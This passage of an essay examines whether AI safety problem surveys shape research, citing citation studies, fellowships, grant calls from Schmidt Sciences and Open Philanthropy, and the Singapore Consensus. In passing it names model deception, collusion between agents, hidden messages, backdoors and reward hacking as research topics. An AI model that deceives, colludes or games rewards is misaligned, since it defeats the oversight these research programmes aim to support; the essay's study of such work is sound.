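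Finally, people can't switch freely. Kitcher mentions the difficulties of retraining, and Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, argues that institutions inside and outside science also affect whether a community reaches the best distribution. If the eight people who leave the crowded problem have only half their usual chance of success while they learn the new subject, the expected number of solutions rises from 1.04 to 1.11, not to 1.30. Newcomers have less to give up. If eight newcomers who can do either kind of work equally well join a field divided 18 and 2, they raise the expected number to 1.50 by choosing the neglected problem, but only to 1.13 by choosing the crowded one. This is a good reason to write surveys for first-year students.

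### Predictions that data could check

If clear tasks and starting points matter, questions that include them should attract more follow-up work than vague questions in the same survey. In the language-model survey, for example, the request for collusion benchmarks should lead to more work than the general question about how to train agents not to collude. Comparing questions within one survey removes the effect of the field's overall growth. But the clear questions may already have been easier or more popular, so a fair test would also have to count earlier papers on each question.

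If the effort of switching topics deters researchers, a public list should influence newcomers more than established researchers. This difference might not show up in a count of all papers, because most come from people who had already chosen their topics before the list appeared. Doctoral projects begun after its publication would be a better measure. Work on problems that need many people should grow in jumps as whole groups move to them, and the signatories' own groups should be among the first to move.

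In the models, whether lists spread researchers out or bunch them together depends on the starting point and on what readers know about one another. The before-and-after comparison that would test Krueger and Anwar's hope could show which happened. Faster growth in neglected listed topics than in similar unlisted ones would suggest spreading, while the fastest growth in listed topics that were already popular would suggest bunching.

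Neither result would show whether the field was better off, because that also depends on how valuable the topics are. Economists have the same difficulty. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025) estimates how to divide resources among researchers to maximise their total output, but it assumes a single multiplier converts every researcher's private value from output into social value. That assumption would leave out much of what a survey's authors care about, as they often choose a problem because they think its social value is unusually high.

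Conveners may also list topics that researchers have already started to take up, and work on those would have grown without the survey. The best comparison for listed problems would be problems the conveners seriously considered and then cut. Researchers could identify these from early drafts, if the conveners kept the drafts and were willing to share them.

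## Evidence from citations, courses and fellowships

If problem surveys change what people work on, later papers and newcomers' projects should show it. Citations are the easiest evidence to collect, but an author can cite a survey without having taken anything from it. For example, a paper on a new jailbreak might cite Anwar and colleagues in its opening for the claim that language model safety is still an unsolved problem, even if the researchers chose their topic and finished their experiments before any of them opened the survey.

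Citation totals also vary with the database and the date. A journal-only database misses much of the machine learning literature, which appears mainly in conference proceedings. Anwar and colleagues posted their survey as a preprint on 15 April 2024 and revised it on 6 September, and the journal version appeared on 17 September. A database that treats the preprint and the article as separate works will split their citations between two entries.

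### What authors take from the papers they cite

In 2018, Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues emailed about 63,000 researchers who had published a paper in 2015 and asked each of them about two references in that paper. About 15% completed the questionnaire. Their answers, reported in *How status of research papers affects the way they are read* (2022), covered 17,154 citations across 15 fields, including oncology, economics and telecommunications.

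Teplitskiy and colleagues mainly asked respondents how much a cited work had influenced the research choices in their paper. A "minor" influence meant something like an extra sentence in the discussion, a "moderate" one an additional analysis, and a "major" one the choice of theory or method. "Very major" meant that the cited work had motivated the whole project. Excluding self-citations, respondents rated the influence as minor or very minor for 54% of citations and as major or very major for 17.6%.

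The top answer is closest to what the convener of a problem survey hopes for. The 17.6% combines the top two answers, so the share of citations that record a project's origin must be smaller.

Famous papers had more influence per citation. On average, a reference with a single citation had a 6.2% chance of having at least a major influence on the respondent, compared with 15.6% for one with 1,000 citations and 20.6% for one with 10,000. These figures come from a statistical model that adjusts for factors such as the respondent's expertise, so they don't average out to 17.6%. The result was not certain in advance, since the sociologist Susan Leigh Star had complained that authors who cited her classic paper on "boundary objects" tended to miss key features of the concept, and other case studies had found similarly loose citations of well-known work.

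If the same rates held for a problem survey with 1,000 citations, the survey would have influenced a major choice in fewer than 160 of the citing papers. Some of those papers would have used a concept or method from the survey to study a question that did not come from it.

The citation count itself may account for part of the difference between famous and obscure papers. In an experiment in the questionnaire, about 15% of respondents saw a reference's citation count and its rank in the field before they rated its quality. This lowered the overall quality rating by about three points on a percentile scale for papers in the bottom half of the ranking, but made little difference for those in the top half. People who cited highly cited papers had also found them earlier in their projects, more often through a colleague or a talk, and knew their contents better.

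Teplitskiy and colleagues think real differences in quality still explain much of the pattern, because the experimental effects were modest. Every respondent could see the authors' names, so the experiment can't show whether a name like Bengio's makes people read a new survey more carefully.

Computer science was not among the 15 fields, and problem surveys may influence the work that cites them more or less than ordinary papers do. They exist to supply questions, so they should be more likely to motivate whole projects. But a paper whose title begins with "Open Problems in" is also a convenient reference for anyone who only needs to support the claim that a problem is open.

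The same method could settle this for a particular survey. The questionnaire also asked when respondents had first learned of each reference, with answers ranging from before the project started to the review stage. A survey that an author found while drafting the manuscript can't have suggested the paper's research question. At the same response rate, emailing 1,000 authors who had cited a survey would bring in about 150 replies, enough to tell whether it motivated a third of the papers or hardly any. No one appears to have published such a study of an AI safety survey.

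### When a survey draws citations away from its sources

A problem survey can also change how often people cite other papers. In *Creative Destruction*, McMahan and McFarland (2021) examined what happens to an article once a review article has cited it, using 5.9 million articles published in 1,155 journals between 1990 and 2016. They counted as reviews only articles in the Annual Reviews journals, whose editors invite experts to summarise a field. About 509,000 of the articles had been cited by at least one such review.

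McMahan and McFarland found that a review usually draws attention away from the articles it covers, because later authors cite the review instead.

The study used a statistical model of how many citations an article receives each year after publication, excluding citations from the reviews themselves. The model accounts for the normal rise and fall of interest, which peaks about five years after publication, and for differences between journals and subjects. It also includes a measure of how often an article is cited alongside reviewed work, which helps separate the effect of a review from reviewers' tendency to choose certain kinds of article.

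In the model's baseline estimate, a first review reduces an article's citations by about 11% in every later year. When the model accounts for each article's characteristics, the median effect is a fall of nearly 40% in yearly citations for each review. Around 30% of reviewed articles gain citations, and about one in eight of those more than double them. The gains go mainly to articles that connect separate clusters of research and become standard references for the topic.

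Problem surveys could draw fewer citations away from the studies they cover than Annual Reviews articles do. An Annual Reviews article mostly condenses finished work, so someone who only needs the result can cite the review alone. Anyone who takes up an open problem has to build on the earlier studies and will probably cite them too. The study's findings may also not carry over to machine learning, because its Web of Science data cover journals much better than conference proceedings.

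Even a weak effect would distort the obvious measures of uptake (work that takes up a listed problem). A survey's citation count could rise because authors cite it in place of a dozen older papers, even if nobody has started new work on its problems. Citations of a recommended starting point could also fall while research on its topic grew. For example, authors who once cited the study of collusion by Motwani and colleagues might begin to cite the language-model survey for the same point.

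A partial remedy is to look for papers that cite both the survey and the study it recommends extending. These papers are more likely to result from the survey's recommendation than papers that cite only the survey, though their authors may have found the older study before they read the survey.

The finding about standard references also matters for Krueger and Anwar's hope of spreading researchers across more topics. A survey might draw more people to data poisoning but lead them all to the same few papers. They would then probably start from similar methods, and the field would gain less variety than one would expect from the number of topics.

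### Following a question into later papers

A more direct test is to take a listed question and look for later papers that try to answer it. This works best when the question is distinctive enough that two groups are unlikely to think of it independently. The questions in the language-model survey vary greatly in how distinctive they are.

One of the most distinctive questions in Anwar and colleagues' survey is about training language models on text labelled as good or bad, so that they can later produce the good kind. Korbak and colleagues used only these two labels. Anwar and colleagues ask how to extend the method to finer judgements, such as scores for harmlessness and helpfulness. A paper that did this would be easy to recognise, but the idea might have come from Korbak's paper rather than from the survey, since anyone working on the method would need to read Korbak's paper.

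Another question is how a model's size affects its vulnerability to data poisoning at different stages of training. A fairly obvious way to test this is to poison the training data of several models of different sizes and compare the results. Machine learning researchers routinely ask how an effect changes with scale, so a security team could easily arrive at this question without a list of open problems.

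At the other extreme, Anwar and colleagues ask to what extent models represent concepts linearly (roughly, as directions in the space of their internal activity). This idea was already known as the linear representation hypothesis, and people were already testing it when the survey appeared, so later papers about it provide almost no evidence of the survey's influence.

Many of the other questions also continue work already under way. One is which learning algorithms a language model can carry out while it reads a prompt, without any change to its parameters. Anwar and colleagues note that earlier studies pointed to gradient descent, the standard step-by-step method of reducing error, while a newer one found that these models could also carry out faster methods. The researchers in that dispute had good reason to continue without encouragement. Including questions that people are already working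 on is sensible, but it makes the list's own effect harder to detect.

The clearest evidence that a survey influenced a matching paper would be a statement in the paper that its question came from a particular section of the survey. A citation in the opening paragraph is much weaker evidence. A missing citation doesn't rule out influence, because a supervisor may have read the survey and passed on the question without mentioning its source.

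Explicit credit can mislead too. Authors may finish a project and then look for a respected source that calls their problem important, since a sentence like "Anwar and colleagues identify this as an open question" can help persuade a reviewer. Others may not cite the list that gave them an idea because they want the idea to look original. An interview or a dated project proposal would be more reliable evidence of a project's origin than the published text.

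Publication dates can rule out some matches. Work on a paper published in May 2024 almost certainly began before the survey's first version appeared in April. Dates are less helpful for later papers, since a project published in 2025 could have started before or after the survey.

The choice of questions also matters, because a search that starts from the best-known follow-up papers will find successes and miss the questions that led to no papers. It would be fairer to draw 20 of the 214 questions at random, search for work on each from before and after the survey, and ask the researchers who wrote the later papers where their questions came from. No one appears to have published such a study of the language-model survey or the interpretability survey, so it is not known how many of their questions have led to papers that would not otherwise exist.

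### A list's effect and the general trend

Counting all the papers on a topic avoids the problem of who credits whom, but AI safety has grown quickly, so papers on nearly every topic in it should increase whether or not a survey lists the topic. Separating a survey's effect from this growth requires a comparison group. The invented example below matches each listed topic with an unlisted one that had the same number of papers before the survey came out.

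| | Papers a year before the survey | Papers a year after it | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed topics | 40 | 100 | 60 |
| Matched unlisted topics | 40 | 85 | 45 |

The listed topics gained 60 papers a year, while the unlisted topics gained 45. The survey can account for at most 15 of the 60 extra papers, and only if the two groups would otherwise have grown by the same amount.

Conveners may list topics that are already growing, so the listed topics might have grown faster than the others even without the survey. Earlier data can partly correct for this. If the listed topics had already been gaining five papers on the others in each earlier period of the same length, the older trend would account for five of the 15 extra papers, and only the other 10 could be attributed to the survey.

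The survey might also have drawn people away from the unlisted topics. Suppose that both groups would have reached 90 papers without it, and that it added 10 to the listed topics and took five from the others. The table would look the same, with a gap of 15, but the field would have gained only five papers. The survey could also have brought newcomers into the field, some of whom settled on unlisted topics. Those topics would then have grown partly because of the survey, and the gap of 15 would be too low an estimate of its effect.

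Chance alone could account for a gap this large. If papers appear independently, a count of 100 in one year could easily have been 90 or 110. Combining the uncertainty in all four counts gives the gap a standard error of about 16, which is larger than the gap. If every count were ten times larger, the gap would be 150 and its standard error about 51, and chance would be an unlikely explanation. A researcher could get counts that large only by pooling many topics, and could not then tell which ones had grown.

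Finding the comparison group may be the hardest part. The 214 questions in the language-model survey cover so much of its subject that they omit few comparable topics. The topics that Anwar and colleagues deliberately left out, such as recommender systems, would make a poor match because they have different researchers and funders. A narrower survey would be easier to study because it would leave out more comparable topics, even if it had less influence.

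### Courses, fellowships and single-author lists

There is the least evidence about newcomers, the readers Anwar and colleagues most wanted to reach. No published study appears to examine how often AI safety courses assign these surveys, or whether the surveys affect which projects people choose when they enter the field through a fellowship.

A course syllabus would be useful but limited evidence of a survey's influence, since an instructor might assign the survey only because it summarises the literature well. To find out whether it affected which problems students chose, someone would have to compare their later work with that of students who took the same course before the survey was assigned.

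Fellowship projects are more direct evidence of how researchers choose problems, but mentors often suggest the projects, and some mentors also write surveys. Stephen Casper has led a research stream at MATS, and Joseph Miller, who co-wrote the interpretability survey with him, listed MATS as his affiliation. One of Casper's fellows might work on a problem from a survey he co-wrote without ever having read the survey, because Casper helped shape both the project and the list of problems.

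Interpretability also had lists for newcomers before the large survey. Neel Nanda published a list of 200 open problems in mechanistic interpretability in 2022 and later co-wrote the interpretability survey, which has 29 authors. Apollo Research, which organized that survey, had already published a list of more than 45 project ideas. A student who began an interpretability project in 2025 could have found a suitable problem in any of these, and some problems may well appear in more than one.

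Nanda's list is a useful comparison because it is about as long as the language-model survey's list of 214 questions but has one author instead of 42. If newcomers take up its problems as often as the survey's, a large author group may add little to a list's value for them, though it may still affect the list's standing with funders or policymakers. A single author can also write for one kind of reader and revise the list without consulting anyone. But the list then reflects one person's view of what matters, and its readers may all work on the problems that person favours.

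Comparing the two lists' results directly would not isolate the effect of who wrote them, though. Nanda covered one research area, while Anwar and colleagues covered language-model safety as a whole, and Nanda's list came out more than a year earlier. Newcomers who had heard of Nanda might also have chosen interpretability anyway and used his list only to pick a project.

Online discussion provides limited evidence of how people received the interpretability survey. Sharkey announced it on the forum LessWrong on 29 January 2025, and by June the post had 68 points from readers' votes and no comments. His post four days earlier, about a new method for taking a network's parameters apart, had 107 points and 21 comments. One of his research posts from August 2024 had 68 points and 10 comments, and another had 42 points and eight comments.

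The survey was therefore about as popular as his other work, but nobody used the announcement to ask about a problem, claim one or look for a partner. This is only weak evidence of indifference, because the announcement takes about a minute to read and leads to a long paper, and people who wanted to discuss it could have done so with colleagues or elsewhere online.

Some people doubt that a better list would help much, because few researchers stay motivated for long on a question somebody else chose. Even a small contribution takes months and can be intimidating to begin. Researchers also have their own ideas about what matters, and a long survey may give them no reason to choose one question over the next. Someone working alone in the evenings is especially likely to give up when the first experiment fails.

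The objection is persuasive for volunteers but less so for doctoral students, who often start with a supervisor's question and come to regard it as their own. A salary, regular meetings, colleagues and the prospect of a thesis are part of what keeps them going. Fellowships offer similar support for a shorter time. If listed questions turn out to be popular among fellows and students but not volunteers, the support probably matters more than the list.

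Readers may also use a survey without adopting any of its questions. A student could read the entry on collusion, find all the questions too broad, and think of a narrower one about how two particular models negotiate. The survey would have helped the student, but anyone searching for answers to the listed questions would probably miss the resulting work. Interviews would be the only practical way to find such cases.

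A fellowship could test the effect on newcomers by giving a survey to a randomly selected half of its fellows before they choose projects. Assessors who don't know who received it would then judge whether each project matches a listed question. In a group of 60, if 15 of the 30 fellows who received the survey chose a matching project, compared with six of the other 30, chance would be an unlikely explanation. A result of nine against six would be inconclusive, so a single programme of this size could detect only a large effect. The organisers would also have to stop the fellows from sharing the survey, which would be difficult if they all worked in one office.

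## Evidence from grant calls and studies of funding

A problem survey can also influence research through funders. If a foundation turns some of a survey's problems into a grant call (a published invitation to apply for money on named topics), researchers who have never opened the survey may work on its questions. Funders usually list topics, sums and deadlines in these calls, but they rarely explain how they chose the topics.

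Schmidt Sciences, a foundation that Eric and Wendy Schmidt fund, is the best case to study. Apollo Research wrote the January 2025 interpretability survey on behalf of Schmidt Sciences, which opened a grant call in the same field in 2026.

### A broad survey and a narrow call

*New RFP on Interpretability from Schmidt Sciences* invites proposals for ways to detect deceptive behaviour in language models and to steer the models' reasoning so that the behaviour stops. The foundation offers between $300,000 and $1 million for projects lasting one to three years, and applications are due by 26 May 2026. It describes the programme as a pilot that could lead to a significantly larger investment.

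The foundation counts a model as deceptive when what it says or does contradicts what it internally represents as true or best. That includes falsehoods, misplaced confidence, selective omission, agreeing with users at the expense of the truth, and tampering with evidence. Even defined this broadly, deception is a small part of what the survey covers. Sharkey and colleagues also discuss how to improve interpretability methods in general, how to apply them to many goals, and which social and philosophical problems the field faces.

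Much interpretability research in recent years has tried to improve sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into features that people can recognise. The call excludes such projects unless they also test whether the improvement helps with monitoring or steering. It also excludes work on predicting how models will generalise, extracting knowledge from them, or using them in science, unless the applicants assess what the work contributes to the study of deception. The survey, by contrast, treats several of these as worthwhile uses of interpretability in their own right.

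The foundation also takes a side in a dispute that the survey left open. It wants interpretability tools to outperform methods that need no access to a model's internal parameters. For example, a tool that detects lying from a model's internal activity would add nothing of practical use if a second model could detect it equally well by reading the conversation. Someone with a promising but uncompetitive method could cite the survey in its defence, but would have a weak application under this call. The foundation still welcomes negative results that show where simpler methods consistently do better.

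The call's text mentions "relevant open problems" but doesn't name the survey. It cites seven numbered references for specific claims, for instance that models often mislead users and that no universal detector of deception exists yet, but gives no source for its questions.

Schmidt Sciences had chosen deception as its focus before the call opened. Its programme page, *AI Interpretability*, names that focus and announces a competition between two sides, while still promising further funding later in 2026. Cadenza Labs' *Red Team* (2026) is a call for teams to build datasets of language-model lies, offering a $10,000 stipend, up to $2,000 for computing and possibly another $15,000. Opposing teams then try to detect the lies without knowing in advance what kinds to expect. Proposals were due on 31 March 2026, about 14 months after the survey came out.

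### Three explanations for the overlap

The survey the foundation sponsored may have led to its call, even though the survey covered a whole field and the call funds only one part of it. Foundation staff might have learned from the survey that interpretability lacked agreed tests of usefulness, and then picked deception as a subject on which a test was possible. The competition and the insistence on comparisons with simpler methods both fit this account well, but neither the call nor the programme page confirms it.

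The funder could also have influenced the survey. Schmidt Sciences certainly did so in one sense, by sponsoring the work, but whether a sponsor's interests affect a document's content is a separate question. Energy research offers some evidence on this. The Russell Sage Foundation's *How Funding Sources Impact University Energy Center Attitudes Towards Natural Gas* describes an analysis by Almond, Du and Papp of more than a million sentences in reports by 26 university energy centres in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. Papp told Gizmodo, in *How Oil Gas Funding Distorts Energy Research*, that centres with fossil-fuel funding wrote more favourably about natural gas than about renewables, while centres less dependent on that funding preferred renewables. This doesn't prove that the money changed anyone's opinion, since gas companies may choose to fund centres that already like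 gas.

Schmidt Sciences probably did not steer the survey towards the foundation's later topic, because Sharkey and colleagues covered the whole field of interpretability. The foundation more likely influenced which field got a survey at all. Data poisoning had no sponsored survey of comparable size, and a student comparing the two topics in 2025 would have found interpretability much better mapped.

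The remaining explanation is that the survey and the Schmidt call both drew on ideas that were already common among researchers. The strongest evidence for this is another funder's call from a year earlier, which contained the main elements of the Schmidt call.

### Open Philanthropy wrote its own list

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is the largest funder of AI safety work. In *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), it planned to spend about $40 million over five months on 21 research areas, with typical grants of $50,000 to $5 million. It invited both experts and people who had barely thought about the topics to apply, and asked for only 300 words at first.

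One area was the practical use of techniques that draw on a model's internal activity. Open Philanthropy required applicants to compare these with the strongest techniques that don't. Another area was monitoring with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on that internal activity. Open Philanthropy was especially interested in probes that distinguish true statements from false ones, because an accurate lie detector for language models would expose many other kinds of bad behaviour. Schmidt Sciences made both the comparison and lie detection central to its 2026 call.

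Applications to Open Philanthropy closed on 15 April 2025, less than three months after the interpretability survey appeared, so staff had probably chosen most of the topics before they could read the published version. They did know its authors' work. The accompanying guide, Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP Research Areas* (2025), repeatedly cites Neel Nanda and takes up a proposal by Bilal Chughtai and Lucius Bushnaq to break a network's parameters into parts, rather than analyse its activity as most methods do. The authors' individual papers and posts could therefore have influenced the funder even without the survey.

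The guide looks a lot like a problem survey, but it comes from a single organisation and comes with funding. Most areas have a motivation, references and example projects, and many have conditions that a proposal must meet. Open Philanthropy drew up the areas with its technical advisers and admits that they are biased towards subjects its grant evaluators know. It also set a high bar for three areas, partly because it might be unable to tell useful proposals from useless ones in some of them. This limits what any survey can do in practice for a neglected topic, because a foundation with nobody who can judge proposals on a problem has reason not to fund them, even if forty experts call the problem important.

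Because funders have to judge proposals, they also define success more precisely, which shows applicants what would count as an answer. Robust unlearning, for example, means removing dangerous knowledge from a model so thoroughly that nobody can get it back. In Open Philanthropy's preferred test, an opposing team gets the model's parameters and some of the removed facts, and trains the model on those facts. If the model then recalls other removed facts, the knowledge was still there.

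The call is also a modest test of Krueger and Anwar's hope to shift attention from jailbreaking to neglected topics such as data poisoning. Open Philanthropy made jailbreaks one of its eight favourite areas, although it asked for less common work on inputs that lead a model, preferably by accident, to pursue harmful goals competently.

The funder also favoured research on backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, which are closely related to data poisoning. But it wanted studies in which the attacker has full control of the model's parameters, and it gave low priority to attackers with limited control. A study of how much harm an attacker could do by planting a few documents in the training data would probably have been a poor fit. Nine months after the language-model survey came out, the field's largest funder was still paying for much the same division of effort that Krueger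 and Anwar had criticised.

### Citations in the calls

Neither the call nor the guide mentions the language-model survey or the interpretability survey in its text. Open Philanthropy does cite "Amodei et al" on reward hacking, apparently the 2016 list of five problems, to support its claim that a capable system could exploit flaws in human feedback.

Schmidt Sciences cites more lists in a second, broader programme, which funds projects based on its research agenda, *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026). The programme offers two tiers of grants, one of up to $1 million and another of $1 million to $5 million or more (Schmidt Sciences, 2026). The agenda covers how misalignment arises, how to measure and correct it, and how to oversee systems more capable than their supervisors. The foundation directs projects that are only about interpretability to the pilot programme.

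The agenda cites "Casper et al., 2023", almost certainly the RLHF survey, for the known limitations of current alignment methods. This is a clear case of a funder's document citing a large problem survey, but the citation only supports a background claim. The agenda credits none of its questions to the survey.

Schmidt Sciences asks in its agenda which evaluation designs can detect collusion between agents in realistic settings. This question closely resembles the language-model survey's request for collusion benchmarks, and the agenda cites the same study by Motwani and colleagues. Open Philanthropy's guide cites it too, and suggests looking for ways to paraphrase messages between models so that no hidden information gets through, an idea that also appears in the survey's discussion of collusion. Neither funder mentions Anwar and colleagues. Their staff could have read the survey and credited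 only the original study, but they are at least as likely to have known the study directly.

| Call | Deadline | Money | Topics | Problem lists cited by name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, technical safety | 15 April 2025 | About $40 million in total | 21 areas, including jailbreaks, control, transparency and theory | Amodei and colleagues |
| Schmidt Sciences, trustworthy AI | 17 May 2026 | Up to $1 million, or $1 million to $5 million or more, per project | Misalignment, measurement and correction, oversight, multi-agent risks | Casper and colleagues; Dafoe and colleagues |
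| *New RFP on Interpretability from Schmidt Sciences* | 26 May 2026 | $300,000 to $1 million per project | Detecting and correcting deceptive behaviour | None |

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe and colleagues in the table) is a 2020 list about how AI systems could cooperate with one another and help people to cooperate. It is also the list most closely connected to a new source of money. The Cooperative AI Foundation started in 2021 with $15 million from the Center for Emerging Risk Research, and Allan Dafoe, the list's first author, became one of its trustees. The order of events suggests that the list helped to attract the money, though the donor may already have shared the authors' interest. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), the donor now operates as Macroscopic, and cooperation between advanced AI systems is still one of its few AI priorities.

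Other funders have published their own lists. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, released a document on AI research priorities in January 2015 and gave about $7 million to 37 projects later that year, most of it from a donation by Elon Musk. The UK's AI Security Institute opened its Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million and its own research agenda. In each case one organisation was responsible for both the list and the money, so these examples are poor evidence that a list by outside researchers can change a funder's plans.

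Calls also account for only part of the money. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, whose figures are often best guesses, puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 spending on AI safety at $400 million, ten times the budget of the organisation's technical call. Schmidt Sciences gave about $10 million in 27 grants. Coefficient Giving usually finds grantees through its own research, not through applications. If one of its grant officers read a survey and then approached one of the survey's authors, the survey would have influenced funding without any public record of its role.

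### Whether targeted money changes what scientists study

Even a grant call copied from a survey would do little to change what researchers work on if the grants went to people already working on those topics. Most economic studies of whether targeted funding changes research topics cover energy and medicine, where governments have run large targeted programmes long enough to produce data.

Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues (2026), in *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research*, studied grants from the US Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation. They matched each group of funded scientists with similar scientists who had no such grant, and compared the text of both groups' publications with the topic of the grant. The unfunded group shows how far the field was moving toward that topic anyway.

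Popp and colleagues found that funded scientists moved closer to the grant topic than their matched controls. The shift was largest for ARPA-E, a Department of Energy agency that supports difficult clean-energy projects and tries to attract scientists from other fields. General calls from the National Science Foundation's traditional divisions led to smaller shifts. On this evidence, the narrow Schmidt call should change its winners' topics more than a call that accepted work on any problem in the interpretability survey. A funder that wanted to use a survey to move researchers to new topics would do better to fund work on one of its problems than on the whole list.

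Some of the apparent effect may arise because the grants went to scientists who were already about to turn to clean energy. These scientists have more reason to apply for a clean-energy grant, and reviewers may prefer applicants whose plans already fit. Matching on past publications can't fully remove this bias, because plans don't appear in old papers. A more convincing study would compare winners with applicants who only just missed the cut, or use sudden changes in a programme's budget that individual scientists could not have influenced.

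*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) studied how biomedical researchers respond when the US National Institutes of Health offer money for specified topics. It concluded that it takes a substantial amount of money to move a scientist even to a slightly different topic. It also found that targeted grants may attract more productive scientists, which could more than make up for the extra cost. If switching is that expensive, a survey that describes a problem well but offers no money probably won't move many established researchers.

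Funding also takes time to produce papers. *Economic Analysis of Scientific Publications and Implications for Energy Research and Development* (Popp, 2016) estimated that an additional $1 million of government funding for alternative energy led to one or two additional publications, with delays of up to ten years. At that rate, Open Philanthropy's $40 million would produce 40 to 80 additional papers, some of them in the 2030s. AI safety research is probably much faster and cheaper, since many experiments need only computing time and a few months. Even so, projects funded under the 2026 Schmidt calls can run until 2029, so counting papers now would miss most of their results.

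Switching topics is probably also easier in AI safety. A machine learning researcher moving from jailbreaks to lie detection can keep the same models, code and much of the same mathematics, whereas a chemist moving into battery research may need a new laboratory. But AI companies compete for the same people with high salaries and far more computing power than a university can offer. A grant that would be generous in energy research may not keep a good interpretability researcher in academia, let alone change what that person studies. Neither difference has been measured, so the energy and medical results are a better guide to the direction of the effect in AI safety than to its size.

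It also matters whether the researchers entering a funded area come from other fields or are new to research. The Sloan Foundation's grant description for the Popp study, *Syracuse University*, raises the possibility that established researchers who move to where the funding is speed up the new area at the expense of the one they leave. New researchers would avoid this problem. Dugoua (2025), in *How Does Government Funding Fuel Scientists*, tests whether Department of Energy money produces new energy scientists, using doctoral dissertations from 1980 to 2020 and patents. Dugoua points out that economic models of clean-energy policy often assume a fixed supply of researchers, and cites Paul Romer's argument that research subsidies achieve little unless universities can train more scientists in response.

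Earlier work by Dugoua and Gerarden found that new inventors respond less to incentives than inventors already in clean energy. This is some evidence against the expectation that newcomers will be the easiest to attract to a listed problem, though inventors who file patents are a different group from first-year doctoral students.

AI safety may soon face the same shortage of people. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* forecasts that Coefficient Giving's spending will rise from $400 million in 2025 to $1 billion in 2026. Universities can't train doctoral students nearly that fast, so for several years much of the extra money will probably go to higher pay, more computing power, and competition for the same researchers. A grant call on one listed problem would then draw some of its researchers away from another.

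## Evidence from policy documents

Few officials have time to read a 100-page survey of research problems. Reuel and colleagues attached a two-page policy brief to theirs, but a survey can also reach governments through shorter documents that other people write. A well-documented example is the *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of AI safety research priorities from a conference that Singapore hosted. Its drafters used two of the large surveys as sources, and officials from several countries took part.

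### How thirteen lists became one

The drafters started from the International AI Safety Report and 13 other documents that set research priorities or classify risks. The 13 include the surveys by Anwar and colleagues and Reuel and colleagues, the 2021 list by Hendrycks and colleagues, and documents from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Two of the 13 came from government bodies: the UK AI Security Institute's priorities for a research fund, and guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on managing the misuse of AI models.

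A planning committee of eight turned this material into a consultation draft. Its members included Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report; Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley; and two people from Tsinghua University in Beijing. Everyone attending the conference received the draft. More than 100 people from 11 countries met on 26 April 2025, and participants commented in person and in writing. The final text came out on 8 May after several rounds of changes.

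*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* aims for "points of broad consensus among diverse researchers" but doesn't describe a vote or any other rule for deciding how much agreement was enough. A priority in the final text may have had nearly everyone's support, or it may only have drawn no strong objection in the time available. The organisers write on SCAI's web page that the document "aims to demonstrate substantial consensus", and people with that aim have less reason to record where they failed to agree.

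About 20 of the roughly 110 named contributors worked for governments, official safety institutes or intergovernmental bodies, including the EU's AI Office, the OECD and the safety institutes of Japan, South Korea and the UK. Michael Belinsky of Schmidt Sciences also contributed. These people had the list of open problems before the public did, so whether their employers acted on it matters more than whether it reached them. All of them contributed as individuals, and according to a note in the text their views may differ from those of their organisations, so an official's participation does not commit any government to the list.

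The *Singapore Consensus* covers only technical research on general-purpose AI and leaves out research on policy. It treats effects on jobs and inequality mainly as things to measure, so a minister deciding how to help displaced workers would need another document. The drafters acknowledge this limit, describing technical solutions as necessary but not sufficient. Anwar and colleagues, by contrast, devote one of their survey's three parts to social and economic problems, including weak governance.

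### Agreement between documents that share authors

An official who finds the same problem in a survey and in the Singapore text can't be sure that two groups of experts independently judged it important, because the second group may have taken it from the first.

An example with invented figures shows how much it matters whether groups judge problems independently. Suppose that half of all candidate problems are important, and that a group of experts lists 80% of the important ones and 30% of the others. A problem on one group's list then has a 73% chance of being important. If a second group judges independently and also lists it, the chance rises to 88%. If the second group copies the first group's verdict half of the time, the chance rises only to 79%, and if it always copies, the chance stays at 73%.

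The Singapore drafters had to choose among hundreds of possible topics because their main text is under 30 pages long, and the participants could object to their choices. Their agreement with the surveys is therefore not just the result of copying, but it would be stronger evidence if the drafters had never seen the surveys.

Shared authors weaken this evidence further. Four of the language-model survey's 42 authors contributed to the *Singapore Consensus*, as did six of the governance survey's 33. Bengio and Stephen Casper are in both groups, so the overlap is eight people. That is a small share of the surveys' authors, but some of the eight had a great deal of influence on the *Consensus* text. Bengio and Tegan Maharaj, both advisers on the language-model survey, held two of the eight seats on the *Consensus* planning committee, and Casper was one of five writing coordinators.

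The overlap can also affect the support for a single claim. The drafters write that outside evaluators should ideally be able to test a model without direct access to its parameters and without the developer learning exactly which tests they run. They cite three papers in support, including the governance survey. The idea may well be right, but the three papers are not independent support for it, because Ben Bucknall is an author of all three and Casper of two.

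People who write surveys can also influence a policy document without the survey playing a part. One of the main ideas in the Singapore text is that rival companies and countries have "areas of mutual interest", such as shared reporting of serious incidents, much as competing aircraft manufacturers share safety information. The drafters credit this idea to a 2025 paper on where geopolitical rivals could cooperate. Its authors include Bucknall and Anka Reuel, the governance survey's two lead authors. Counting only citations of the survey would therefore miss some of its authors' influence, but that influence should not be credited to the survey itself.

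The same caution applies to the second edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in July 2026. All eight members of the first edition's planning committee joined the second's 14-member steering committee, and four of the other six members had contributed to the 2025 edition. About 35 people are on both contributor lists. This overlap makes the two editions better evidence of one network's views at two dates than of the views of two separate panels.

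### Citing a list, borrowing its categories and changing a decision

Some government uses of a problem list matter much more than others. A citation is the easiest to find, but it shows only that somebody knew of the document. An agency may also sort its own work under the list's categories. A list matters most when it leads a government to fund, regulate or staff something it would otherwise have left alone.

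*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a one-paragraph notice from Singapore's AI safety institute, announces the consensus document but doesn't mention any use of it.

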